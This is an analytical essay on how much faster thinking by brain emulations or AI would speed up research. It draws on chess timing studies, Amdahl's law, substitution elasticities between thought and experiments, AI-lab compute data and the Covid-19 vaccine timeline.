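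Yampolskiy (2017) argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a dog might learn to play chess decently if it were taught for thousands of years, since its neural network closely resembles ours. Nobody has tried this, but trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and teachers using new methods and longer training have taught complex skills to people once considered unteachable. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by noting that some people with most of their brain missing have near-normal abilities. He regards Walsh's argument as speculation until somebody can experiment on an accurate digital dog.

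Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers still dispute whether signing apes ever used anything like grammar. The best-known man with a drastically reduced brain held an office job, but doctors measured his IQ at 75. All the trainees had human teachers who already knew the skill. If a grandmaster taught a dog chess, that would show that dogs can learn more than we thought, but it wouldn't answer Vinge's question, which was whether the dog would get anywhere by itself. Emulations working at the limits of human knowledge would have nobody cleverer to teach them.

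Yampolskiy's other two replies don't settle the matter. He notes that a faster mind would score higher on IQ tests because they have time limits, but psychologists choose those limits, and a slow candidate would gain in the same way if they were removed. He also compares the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if someone sped it up. Programmers already know how to recognise speech, so the chip only needs to run their program fast enough to keep up with the speaker, whereas the dispute about the dog is over whether it has the necessary program at all.

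### Whether quality is a separate dimension

Bostrom argues for treating quality of thought separately by citing cases in which extra opportunity to learn doesn't help. According to Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, he points to animals that cannot acquire human abilities even with intensive human training, and to people whose autism or other condition impairs a particular ability, such as social understanding. These people have the same chance as anyone else to watch and learn. If a modest difference in the brain can remove a talent that practice does not restore, a different brain might have talents that no human has had.

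Differences among gifted people suggest that quality of thinking still matters at the top of the human range. Sotala reports results from a 50-year American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people. Within the top 1% by ability, 3% of the highest quarter later won tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. Of the highest quarter, 7.5% held patents, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 19% of a separate group selected at one in 10,000. They all had roughly one human lifetime to work with, so the study does not show whether the lowest quarter would have caught up in 500 years. Schooling and ambition may account for some of the gap.

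The physicist David Deutsch argues that a mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and that technology could supply us with both. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. He compares minds to computers. Once a computer has a small set of basic abilities, it can run any program that any other computer can run, and further improvements only make it faster or give it more memory. Deutsch thinks that minds have a similar threshold and that humans are past it.

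If Deutsch is right, the dog is below the threshold, so its example is not evidence about emulations. For a human mind, S(t) would eventually include everything that can be explained. The argument depends on explaining having such a threshold, as computing does, but nobody has proved that it has one.

Hutter reaches part of Deutsch's conclusion with a different argument. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that a child can learn and no mind can improve on. Chess has one too, although no one can compute it in practice. If intelligence in the real world also has an upper bound, minds near the bound can differ only in speed and in how much information they have. If humans were near the bound, they could record a virtual society, replay it in slow motion, and follow what was going on. Hutter doubts that humans are anywhere near it, but he says he can't rule it out.

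### Running a program by hand

People who defend universality often add that a person with pencil, paper and patience could carry out any program step by step, including that of a superior mind. Yampolskiy mentions the closely related Church–Turing thesis, according to which an idealised human with unlimited resources can compute exactly what a universal computer can.

In practice, the only difficulty is the time and storage required. The lowest estimate in the 2008 study of brain emulation was 10^15 operations per second. One second of the other mind's thought would take 32 million years to work out by hand at one operation per second. An emulation would need 32,000 calendar years at k = 1,000, and 32 at k = 1,000,000. The lowest storage estimate, 625 terabytes, would fill about 200 billion pages of notes.

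A person would build a computer to do the work, but could run a superior mind's program on it without understanding its ideas, just as a clerk can add up figures for a physicist without understanding the physics. The person would have the help of a smarter mind without becoming any smarter. They would also have to get the program from somewhere, and the main difficulty is writing it.

A better argument for Deutsch's view is that people routinely make up for limited ability by taking more time. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can do it on paper. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations involve about three causes and six steps, a limit Klein suspects comes from working memory. Adding memory chips to an emulation would not enlarge its working memory, which depends on how the brain is wired. But the emulation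 could write down a fourth cause, or put it in a computer model with a thousand others.

How well extra thinking time substitutes for insight depends on the problem. Suppose a discovery requires noticing that two facts out of 10,000 fit together, and a better mind would notice this at once. An ordinary mind could check all 50 million pairs. At one pair a minute, without a break, that would take 95 years of thinking, or 35 calendar days at k = 1,000. If the discovery needs three facts together, there are 167 billion combinations, and the same search takes 317,000 years of thinking, or 317 calendar years at k = 1,000. Requiring just one more fact changes speed from a good substitute for insight to a very poor one.

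Walsh supports the general point with the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case, however fast it runs. Others require exponentially more work as they get larger. A search that has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so a mind a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same calendar time. Walsh concedes that these are worst cases and that good rules of thumb often find acceptable answers much sooner. Undecidable problems also give humanity no advantage over its emulations, since neither can solve them.

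### What extra minutes buy in chess

Chess offers some of the best evidence on how thinking time affects performance, because others can check the quality of a move and tournaments set different time limits. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot watched players of different strengths choose moves. He remarked that after five seconds the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, roughly the advantage an emulation at k = 180 would have over a player thinking in real time.

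The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared top grandmasters' play in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where each side had less than 30 seconds per move on average. In the slow games, the same players had about three minutes per move. Using a strong chess program, the researchers counted a move as a blunder if it was at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in the fast games and 5.02 in the slow ones. In fast games where they could not see the board, they made 7.63.

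Chabris and Hearst considered the difference between fast and slow games substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, disagrees. He points out that cutting thinking time to less than a sixth raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%, or fewer than two extra blunders in a thousand moves. He argues that so large a cut should have done more harm if strong play came mainly from calculating ahead. He thinks grandmasters rely mostly on recognising patterns, which takes them very little time. He also questions the statistics, since one blunder can lead to another and a few players may have made most of them. In addition, the program caught only gross errors, whereas top players often lose through a series of small ones.

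Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams support Gobet's reading. Kasparov played four to eight opponents at once, so he had a fraction of the usual time for each game. His median performance rating across these matches was 2,682. Grandmasters start at about 2,500, and the best players in the world are rated a little over 2,800. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) judged this performance only slightly below his strength in ordinary tournaments.

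In a study of blitz chess, in which players have only minutes for a whole game, strong players' results closely matched their results in normal chess, while weaker players' results matched less closely. Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger* presents this as evidence that masters use the same quick intuition in both. The close match shows that the best fast players are also the best slow players, but extra time could still improve everyone's moves without changing the ranking.

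Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) avoided this difficulty by looking at individual decisions. They gave players tactical problems and used a chess program to compare each player's initial preferred move with the move finally chosen. Deliberating significantly improved the choices of both experts and weaker players, on easy and hard problems alike. Tactical problems have a clear best move, so calculation is more likely to help with them than in many ordinary positions.

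The difficulty of the position is a third factor, alongside skill and time. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied 24.6 million chess games from a free online server and another 880,000 by some of the world's best players. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* (2016), they found that mistakes depend more on the position than on the player's skill or the time available.

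### Extra time on reasoning tests

School examinations provide a rougher comparison. Brent Bridgeman and colleagues (2004) estimated what American students would gain from more time on the SAT, the college admission test, by removing questions from some 30-minute sections. Cutting a verbal section from 35 questions to 23 gave students about 50% more time per question and raised their scores by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. A similar increase in time raised mathematics scores by less than 30 points.

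Students with high scores gained the most, and those who scored 400 or below gained nothing. This seems similar to the dog's predicament, because a student who doesn't know how to start a problem can't use another minute on it. But the extra time was very short, and a weak student with another year could learn the method.

### From minutes to centuries

None of this evidence covers anything like a thousand subjective years. One could try to extend it by assuming that performance rises with the logarithm of time, so that each doubling of thinking time brings the same improvement:

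performance at speed k = performance at real time + g × log₂(k),

where g is the gain from one doubling. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, since 2^10 = 1,024, and a millionfold speed-up is about twenty. On this assumption, the step from k = 1,000 to k = 1,000,000 is worth no more than the step from 1 to 1,000.

In the Monaco figures, increasing thinking time from half a minute to three minutes, which is 2.6 doublings, removed 1.83 blunders per 1,000 moves. In the formula, that makes g about 0.7 blunders per 1,000 moves for each doubling. But two measurements fit other curves equally well. Each doubling might instead remove the same percentage of the remaining blunders, about 11%, or the players might have no more to gain after three minutes.

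| Time per move | Same number removed per doubling | Same percentage removed per doubling | No gain after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 50 hours | less than zero | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The figures are blunders per 1,000 moves. The logarithmic formula reaches zero at just under seven hours per move and then predicts a negative number of blunders, which is impossible. The other two curves differ by more than a factor of three at 50 hours, and nothing measured in the Monaco games shows which is more accurate. Fifty hours is 1,000 times the thinking time per move in the slow games, so it is what k = 1,000 would give a player whose opponent took three minutes.

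Even a curve that never levels off may rise too slowly to be of much use. In their exchange about self-improving AI, Walsh observes that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the starting level. Yampolskiy answers that some diminishing series have no limit, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... That sum does grow without limit, but it is only about 7.5 after a thousand terms and 14.4 after a million, so a mind whose achievements followed it would do a thousand times more work and not quite double its total.

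Real careers could also go much better than any of these curves suggest, because people can spend time learning as well as working on the problem. Euwe could do so much in five seconds because he had studied chess for years. An emulated amateur with only fifteen minutes to think could not make up for that, but at k = 1,000 the amateur could study for ten subjective years in less than a week. Experiments that vary thinking time but hold skill fixed exclude this gain by design. Talent would still limit how much the amateur gained from ten years of study, and psychologists do not know how a person's skill would develop over 200 years.

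Learning also needs feedback. Sotala reviews research showing that people who practise without it may just repeat their mistakes. He reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which the experts who perform well include mathematicians, physicists, chess masters and weather forecasters, and those who don't include clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers. A common reason for the second group's weaker performance is that they seldom find out promptly whether they were right.

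Some of the fields in the successful group suit a fast mind very well. A computer can check a proof or play chess at any speed, and an emulation can learn from old material by covering up the answer, as chess students do when they guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. But in political forecasting, an emulation at k = 1,000 would wait 274 subjective years to see whether a prediction about events 100 days away came true. It could practise on past events, but if it spent those years reasoning about the future without correction, it might become very sure of something false.

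### One mind and a civilisation

Human history is our only long-run evidence of what minds like ours can do with more time. Since inventing writing about 5,000 years ago, people have gone on to develop quantum mechanics with brains that have changed very little. Anyone who judged the Sumerians by what one of them could work out in a lifetime would have badly underestimated what their descendants could do. Earlier generations were far below whatever limit human thought has, and nothing suggests that ours has reached it. This is good evidence that S(t) continues to grow well past the length of one career, at least for a society.

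At k = 1,000, an emulation would live through 5,000 years in five calendar years. It would not repeat the history of civilisation, because many minds produced that history. The world's 12 million full-time researchers put in 5,000 person-years roughly every three and a half hours. If only total hours mattered, the emulation's five years of work would be trivial.

The emulation's advantage is that its years come one after another, so its later work can build on its earlier work without anyone having to publish, persuade or teach. A chain of reasoning that would normally pass through ten generations could stay in one mind. The drawback is that a single mind keeps its assumptions. Among humans, many scholars worked on the same problem from different starting points, and new generations had no stake in the old answers. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that one fast system could get the same benefit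 by trying different approaches at different times. People can do this up to a point, but a physicist who has believed a theory for 300 years may find it hard to approach the subject as a newcomer.

A fast community would avoid much of this difficulty. A few thousand emulations of varied people running together at k = 1,000 would, like Hutter's virtual society, have colleagues and critics at their own speed. The historical evidence applies much better to them than to a lone genius, though fast emulations, unlike Europe's scientists, could not do experiments as fast as they could think of them.

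### Mental ageing

A thousand subjective years is also about eight times the longest human life on record, which is 122 years. An emulation's program can leave out biological processes such as the death of neurons and the hardening of arteries. But in *The Age of Em*, Hanson still expects minds to become less flexible as they accumulate experience, much as large software systems become harder to change after years of modification. He supposes that an emulation would have a useful career of perhaps a century or two of subjective time. After that, younger minds would do the work better, and the old emulation would retire, probably to a slower and cheaper speed.

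At k = 1,000, an emulation would finish a century-long career in 37 days. Vinge's dog, which lives for a thousand years, and Bostrom's example of a millennium of intellectual work done in a day both leave out any decline with age. By Hanson's figures, an emulation would be past its best after 100 to 200 subjective years.

Nobody knows whether he is right about the cause. Older people generally do worse on unfamiliar puzzles but keep their vocabulary and knowledge for much longer, which would fit either aging cells or learning itself as the cause. If the decline comes from aging cells, a programmer could keep the emulation's neurons at the age of 30. If it comes from learning, because each lasting change in the synapses constrains the next, it would be hard to prevent without also stopping the emulation from learning.

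### Waiting for an answer

Fast emulations might also be lonely. If a colleague outside takes an hour to answer an email, an emulation at k = 1,000 waits six weeks for the reply. At k = 1,000,000, the wait is 114 years, so the emulation could not keep up a friendship with anyone outside in real time. Prisoners in solitary confinement often deteriorate within weeks, and a lone emulation would be isolated for far longer, although it would have books and games and presumably more comfortable surroundings.

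This problem is easier to solve than ageing. The emulation can work with others that run at the same speed, or its operators can pause it until the reply arrives, so that it experiences no wait. But it loses its speed advantage while paused. If an emulation paused after every subjective day of work for an answer that took a human an hour, each of its working days would take slightly more than an hour of calendar time. It would complete roughly 24 working days per calendar day, however fast the computer ran.

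### Starting again from a younger copy

Hanson would deal with ageing by keeping copies of people saved when they were young and flexible. When a fast emulation grows stale, its operators start a new one from the saved copy and give it the next piece of work. The project can then continue for thousands of subjective years, even though no single mind works on it for that long.

The new copy remembers nothing that happened after the save. It can read whatever its predecessor wrote, but the predecessor could not write everything down. Euwe's notebooks did not contain his feel for a chess position, and a scientist's notes do not contain their sense of which results to distrust or which abandoned idea deserves another try. The copy also loses any friendships its predecessor made. Because it is the same person at the same age, it is likely to favor the same approaches and miss the same errors,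 which is less true of a human successor.

Operators could save the emulation later in its career to preserve more of its knowledge, but each restart would then have less time to use it. If its useful career is 100 years and they save it after 40, each restart begins with 40 years of expertise and has 60 years left. If they save it after 80, each restart keeps most of the expertise but has only 20 years left.

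Each new copy would also have more to read than the last. Suppose that a new copy needs one year to absorb every 50 years of its predecessors' work. After 500 years, it would spend ten years of its century catching up. After 5,000 years, which is five calendar years at k = 1,000, catching up would take the whole century and leave no time to contribute. Textbooks would help by condensing the earlier work. Once they were not enough, each copy would have to specialize, as human scholars do, and the project would need several copies at once.

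## How far experiments set the pace for a fast mind

A research project that needs facts nobody has yet must stop to collect them, however fast its members think. Kevin Kelly based his case against sudden technological change on this point in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and he argues that "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. New data come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism cannot be hurried. Similarly, physicists without a collider would learn nothing new about subatomic particles, even if they were a thousand times smarter.

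He is writing about superhuman AI, but the objection applies at least as strongly to emulations, which are no smarter than people. He concedes that such an AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, so he disagrees with the believers about how much. A tenfold gain would have very different consequences from a thousandfold one.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl considered how much a program gains when engineers speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose that a project takes one year at human speed, and let f be its thinking share, the fraction of the year that consists of thought. If the thinkers run k times faster, that part shrinks to f/k of a year, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

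1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

| Thinking share f | k = 50 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 48 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

However fast an emulation thinks, it can speed up a project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the project's time that humans would spend thinking. Unless f is close to 1, extra speed hardly matters once k, the emulation's thinking speed relative to a human's, is in the tens. If f is 90%, raising k from 50 to a million increases the project's speed-up only from 8.5 to 10. Doubts about whether computers could run emulations at k = 1,000,000 therefore matter much less for research than for pure thought.

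Speed helps even when an emulation spends most of its time waiting for experiments. A ten-year project with a thinking share of 90% contains nine years of thought and one year of experiments. At k = 1,000, the thought takes about three days, but the experiments still take a year, which the emulation would experience as a thousand years unless its operators paused it. Without pauses, it would spend 99% of its subjective time waiting, but it would finish in just over a tenth of the time a human team would need.

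It is hard to measure f. A biologist who reads papers while her mice grow old is thinking, but reading faster would not bring the results any sooner. Only thought that delays the next step counts towards f, so a timesheet would overstate it. A timesheet could also understate f, because some of a project's waiting time is spent on other people's thinking, such as a committee's reading of an application. That wait would also shrink if the committee members were fast emulations.

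### Changing the list of experiments

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of experiments, but a mind with more time to plan might change that list. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, names four ways to do so: run each experiment faster, get more information from it, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones.

If these methods cut the calendar time for experiments by a factor of r, the speed-up becomes

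1 / ((1 − f)/r + f/k).

With k = 1,000 and a thinking share of 50%, r = 10 raises the speed-up from 2 to about 20. The planning would need extra thought, but even if fast minds thought 100 times as much about the project as a human team would, they would finish it in a tenth of the time.

*Think Twice* suggests that a better thinker might need only ten experiments where a worse one needs a thousand. This can happen if, for example, one of 1,000 genes causes a defect in a cell and a researcher can switch off any group of genes at once. Testing the genes one at a time might take 999 experiments. The researcher could instead test half of the remaining genes each time and find the right gene in ten experiments.

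No amount of thought guarantees an answer in fewer than ten experiments, because a yes-or-no result can't be relied on to rule out more than half of the possibilities. To do better, the researcher would need to know something beforehand about which genes were likely. Human researchers already know this method, so an emulation would gain only where humans plan their work badly or have no time to plan it.

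Running experiments in parallel works well when none depends on another's result. Ten three-month experiments that must be done in order take two and a half years. A laboratory could finish in three months by running every experiment that might turn out to be needed at the same time. That would take 1,023 experiments if each had two possible results, and more than a billion if each had ten. *Think Twice* describes equipment that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A laboratory could therefore run a thousand small chemical tests at once, but it would struggle to run a thousand clinical trials.

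Smaller experiments can also be quicker. *Think Twice* proposes replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. Fall time varies with the square root of the height, so cutting a 56-metre drop to 56 micrometres reduces it from 3.4 seconds to 3.4 milliseconds, which would seem like 3.4 seconds to an emulation at k = 1,000. But cells are already small, and a human cell in a dish takes about a day to divide.

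Researchers also overlook things in results they already have. One commenter on *Think Twice* pointed out that combining existing data requires no new experiments. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described what fish oil does to the blood, while another described blood abnormalities in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups hardly cited each other. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial found that it helped some patients. Fast emulations could make many such connections in a day, but each would still need a trial.

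*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when scientists produced radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. It estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war. This is weak evidence about the effect of extra thought alone, since engineers had begun work on radar and jet engines before the war, and governments gave wartime scientists vast amounts of equipment as well as more colleagues.

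### How well thought can replace experiments

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Let T be the amount of thought that goes into research and E the number of experiments, both set to 1 at today's level. If the two have equal weight, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½T^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

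When σ = 0.5, output is 2/(1/E + 1/T). If E stays at 1 while T grows without limit, output approaches 2, so unlimited thought only doubles it. Amdahl's law with a thinking share of 50% gives the same result at every speed. Using Amdahl's law therefore amounts to assuming an elasticity of 0.5.

Other elasticities give very different answers:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times the thought | Output with unlimited thought |
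|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

In this formula, Kelly's claim that thought produces nothing without experiments holds when σ is 1 or less. When σ is above 1, thought alone produces some output, which is hard to believe of cell biology or particle physics. But even at σ = 1, a thousand times more thought multiplies output by 32 with no extra experiments. Kelly's examples show that experiments are indispensable, but not how much a fast mind would gain from the same number of them.

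### Estimates from AI laboratories

The most direct attempts to measure the elasticity for fast-growing research labour use data from AI companies, where experiments are run on computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If a company responds to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, computing and labour are good substitutes. In the formula, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing raises the amount of computing per researcher by σ%.

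On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. They then tried a model in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest AI systems. Those systems grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. This model gave an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, so the natural reading of this estimate is zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

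With equal weights, a thousand times more thought would multiply research effort by about 330 on the first estimate and leave it unchanged on the second. The data provide little basis for choosing between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

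The first estimate is also fragile. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes its checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. It is also close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side. At 0.89, with equal weights, a thousand times more thought would multiply research effort by 16.

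Whitfill and Wu have since joined a larger group that calls these findings inconclusive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that laboratories could randomly vary how much labour and computing each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. More cheaply, they could ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

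Such answers would be difficult to extrapolate. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises output by 33% if the elasticity σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference a manager could easily miss. With a thousand times as much thought, output doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows 266-fold if σ is 2. The elasticity may also change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to progress in spurts, improving whatever it is good at until some other necessary part of the work holds everything up. Another economic model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks and leaves out bottlenecks in computing for experiments.

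AI research should be one of the easier fields for a fast mind, since it needs no cells, patients or colliders. But emulated researchers would run on computers that their experiments also need. If one emulation takes 20,000 GPUs, as the 2026 hardware estimate suggests, running each researcher would leave 20,000 fewer GPUs for experiments.

### Slow researchers and fast ones

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies. Each has total computing equal to ten million H100 processors running for a year.

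| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading AI company | mixed | matches the world's best 100 |

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company, AutomatedCorp, whose researchers are software running 50 times faster than people. They guess that NormalCorp could match the entire progress of SlowCorp, which has fewer and slower researchers, in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that if having fewer and slower researchers would reduce progress that much, having more and faster ones should increase it correspondingly. They expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

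The argument works only if thought and computing are reasonably good substitutes. SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's researcher-years, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many. Ignoring staff quality and duplicated work, equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1 would give SlowCorp a sixteenth of NormalCorp's output and AutomatedCorp 50 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, SlowCorp would produce less than a hundredth of NormalCorp's output, and AutomatedCorp slightly less than twice as much. Because SlowCorp does terribly in both cases, its failure is poor evidence that AutomatedCorp would succeed.

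Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection with the example of a farm, where a hundredfold cut in water would ruin the wheat but a hundredfold increase would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power available to researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years. They also see no reason why extra labour should stop helping at today's mix of people and machines.

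A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the number of experiments near the largest scale had not grown in that way. The suggested workaround was to improve smaller AI systems, on which a laboratory could run many full-scale experiments. The commenter thought this might work, but doubted that any number of experiments on systems as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have revealed the methods that later made larger ones so capable. Nobody in the exchange had data to settle the question.

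### A vaccine in eleven months

The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 18 December, 340 days later. An emulation at k = 1,000 would have experienced that wait as about 930 years.

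| Stage | Days | Main reasons for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design to first volunteer | 63 | making and testing the first doses, permission to start |
| First volunteer to start of main trial | 133 | measuring immune responses, choosing a dose, preparing trial sites |
| Start of main trial to first results | 112 | recruiting, giving two doses, waiting for infections |
| First results to authorisation | 32 | more safety data, review |

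Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the total time. Even the few days of design depended on earlier experiments. Researchers studying MERS, a related virus, had already found a change that holds its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and the vaccine's designers made the same change to the new virus's spike protein.

Biology accounted for about twelve weeks of the wait, or a quarter of the total. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, so no participant could count towards the result until six weeks after the first dose. The early trials also needed about six weeks to measure the immune response.

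Another part of the wait was statistical. The main trial enrolled about 30,000 people, gave half of them a placebo, and had to wait until enough of them fell ill. When the first results came in, 95 people had caught the disease, 90 of them in the placebo group. A larger trial would have reached that number sooner.

An effect that large might also have shown up in fewer cases. If a vaccine did nothing, the chance that at most one of the first 20 cases would be in the vaccinated group is about two in 100,000. But 20 cases would give only a rough estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness. No amount of analysis could reliably find a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 among 15,000 vaccinated volunteers, because probably none of them would have had it.

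Institutions caused much of the remaining delay. Moderna slowed recruitment in September to enrol more people from minority groups, and the FDA asked for a median of two months' safety data after the last dose. Scientists could have shortened the wait for infections by deliberately exposing vaccinated volunteers to the virus, but the first study to infect volunteers with it began only in March 2021, in Britain. Fast thinkers could have drafted trial plans and applications in minutes, but the decisions would still have been up to the regulators.

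The twelve weeks of biological waiting plus six weeks to make and check the first doses give a rough lower limit of 126 days. Reaching that limit would have made the project 2.7 times faster. The actual timetable was already much shorter than the previous record of about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Much of the improvement came from new technology and from governments that paid companies to overlap steps they would normally take in order, so r grew considerably without anyone thinking faster.

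### A middle estimate for biology

A vaccine is a single project that follows known steps, and those steps might change. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biophysicist, considers biology as a whole and expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He presents this tenfold speed-up as a middle position between people who expect AI to transform the world within days and people who expect experiments and institutions to limit it to modest gains. His list of obstacles resembles Kelly's, but he thinks intelligence will make it possible to get around many of them over time.

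His imagined AIs are cleverer than Nobel laureates and think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Even if they think 100 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a tenfold speed-up only if thinking takes up at least 91% of research time now, which seems high for laboratory biology. If thinking takes up 50%, a tenfold speed-up would also require experiments to take about a fifth of the time they take now. The estimate therefore relies on the AIs finding better experiments as well as thinking faster.

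Amodei argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few powerful tools, such as gene sequencing, which small groups of talented people invented, and that some of these tools could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They needed some of that time for experiments to learn how CRISPR worked, but a community of fast minds that explored every odd finding in the literature might have discovered this use years sooner.

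### Learning from very little data

A stronger reply to Kelly is that a good enough thinker would need far less data than scientists normally collect. *Think Twice* mentions a study in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. It infers that discoveries, too, might take less information than we suppose.

The portrait shows how much people can do with a little new data when they already have a lot of old data. The respondents had seen Napoleon many times. Picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million, so 168 bits were plenty. Someone who had never seen Napoleon could not have identified him from any number of pixels.

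Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, makes the boldest version of the claim that fast thinking can make up for scarce data in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. The humans in the story are cleverer than we are and live inside a computer, where time passes far more quickly than outside. They receive a few pictures of the outside world, with years to think between them, and work out enough of its physics to eventually take it over. Yudkowsky adds that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one hypothesis by the third frame.

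In a 2023 post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the physicist who blogs as titotal argues that it could not. Three frames show an apple moving down a screen, but they don't show the apple's size or the time between frames. A great many laws of motion would fit, and the simplest of them don't involve curved spacetime.

The size of the effect supports him. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. A camera with 1,000 rows of pixels can locate the apple to about one part in a thousand, so the pictures are about a million times too coarse to show the difference. Yudkowsky claimed only that the mind would be considering the theory, which is much easier than having a reason to believe it, because even a mind that considers every possible theory needs data to choose between them.

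The people in Yudkowsky's story are in much the same position as a fast emulated community, but emulations would be human reasoners rather than ideal ones, so the history of general relativity gives a better idea of what they could do. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Nobody explained the discrepancy correctly until Einstein did in 1915. At k = 1,000, emulations would live through those 56 years in about three weeks of ordinary time.

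Three weeks is optimistic, because the gap between Le Verrier's result and Einstein's theory included new experiments and new mathematics as well as thought. Le Verrier's result also depended on many decades of careful observations, and astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to test whether the Sun bent starlight as Einstein predicted. Thought was a bottleneck between the observations and the eclipse test, but a fast community would still have needed both.

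### Simulating the experiment

Fast minds might also try to simulate an experiment instead of running it. Kelly doubts that this would work in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), where he returns to thinkism. He argues that a model can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and that researchers must then test the model against the real thing at the real thing's pace. He accepts that models help researchers choose the most promising experiments.

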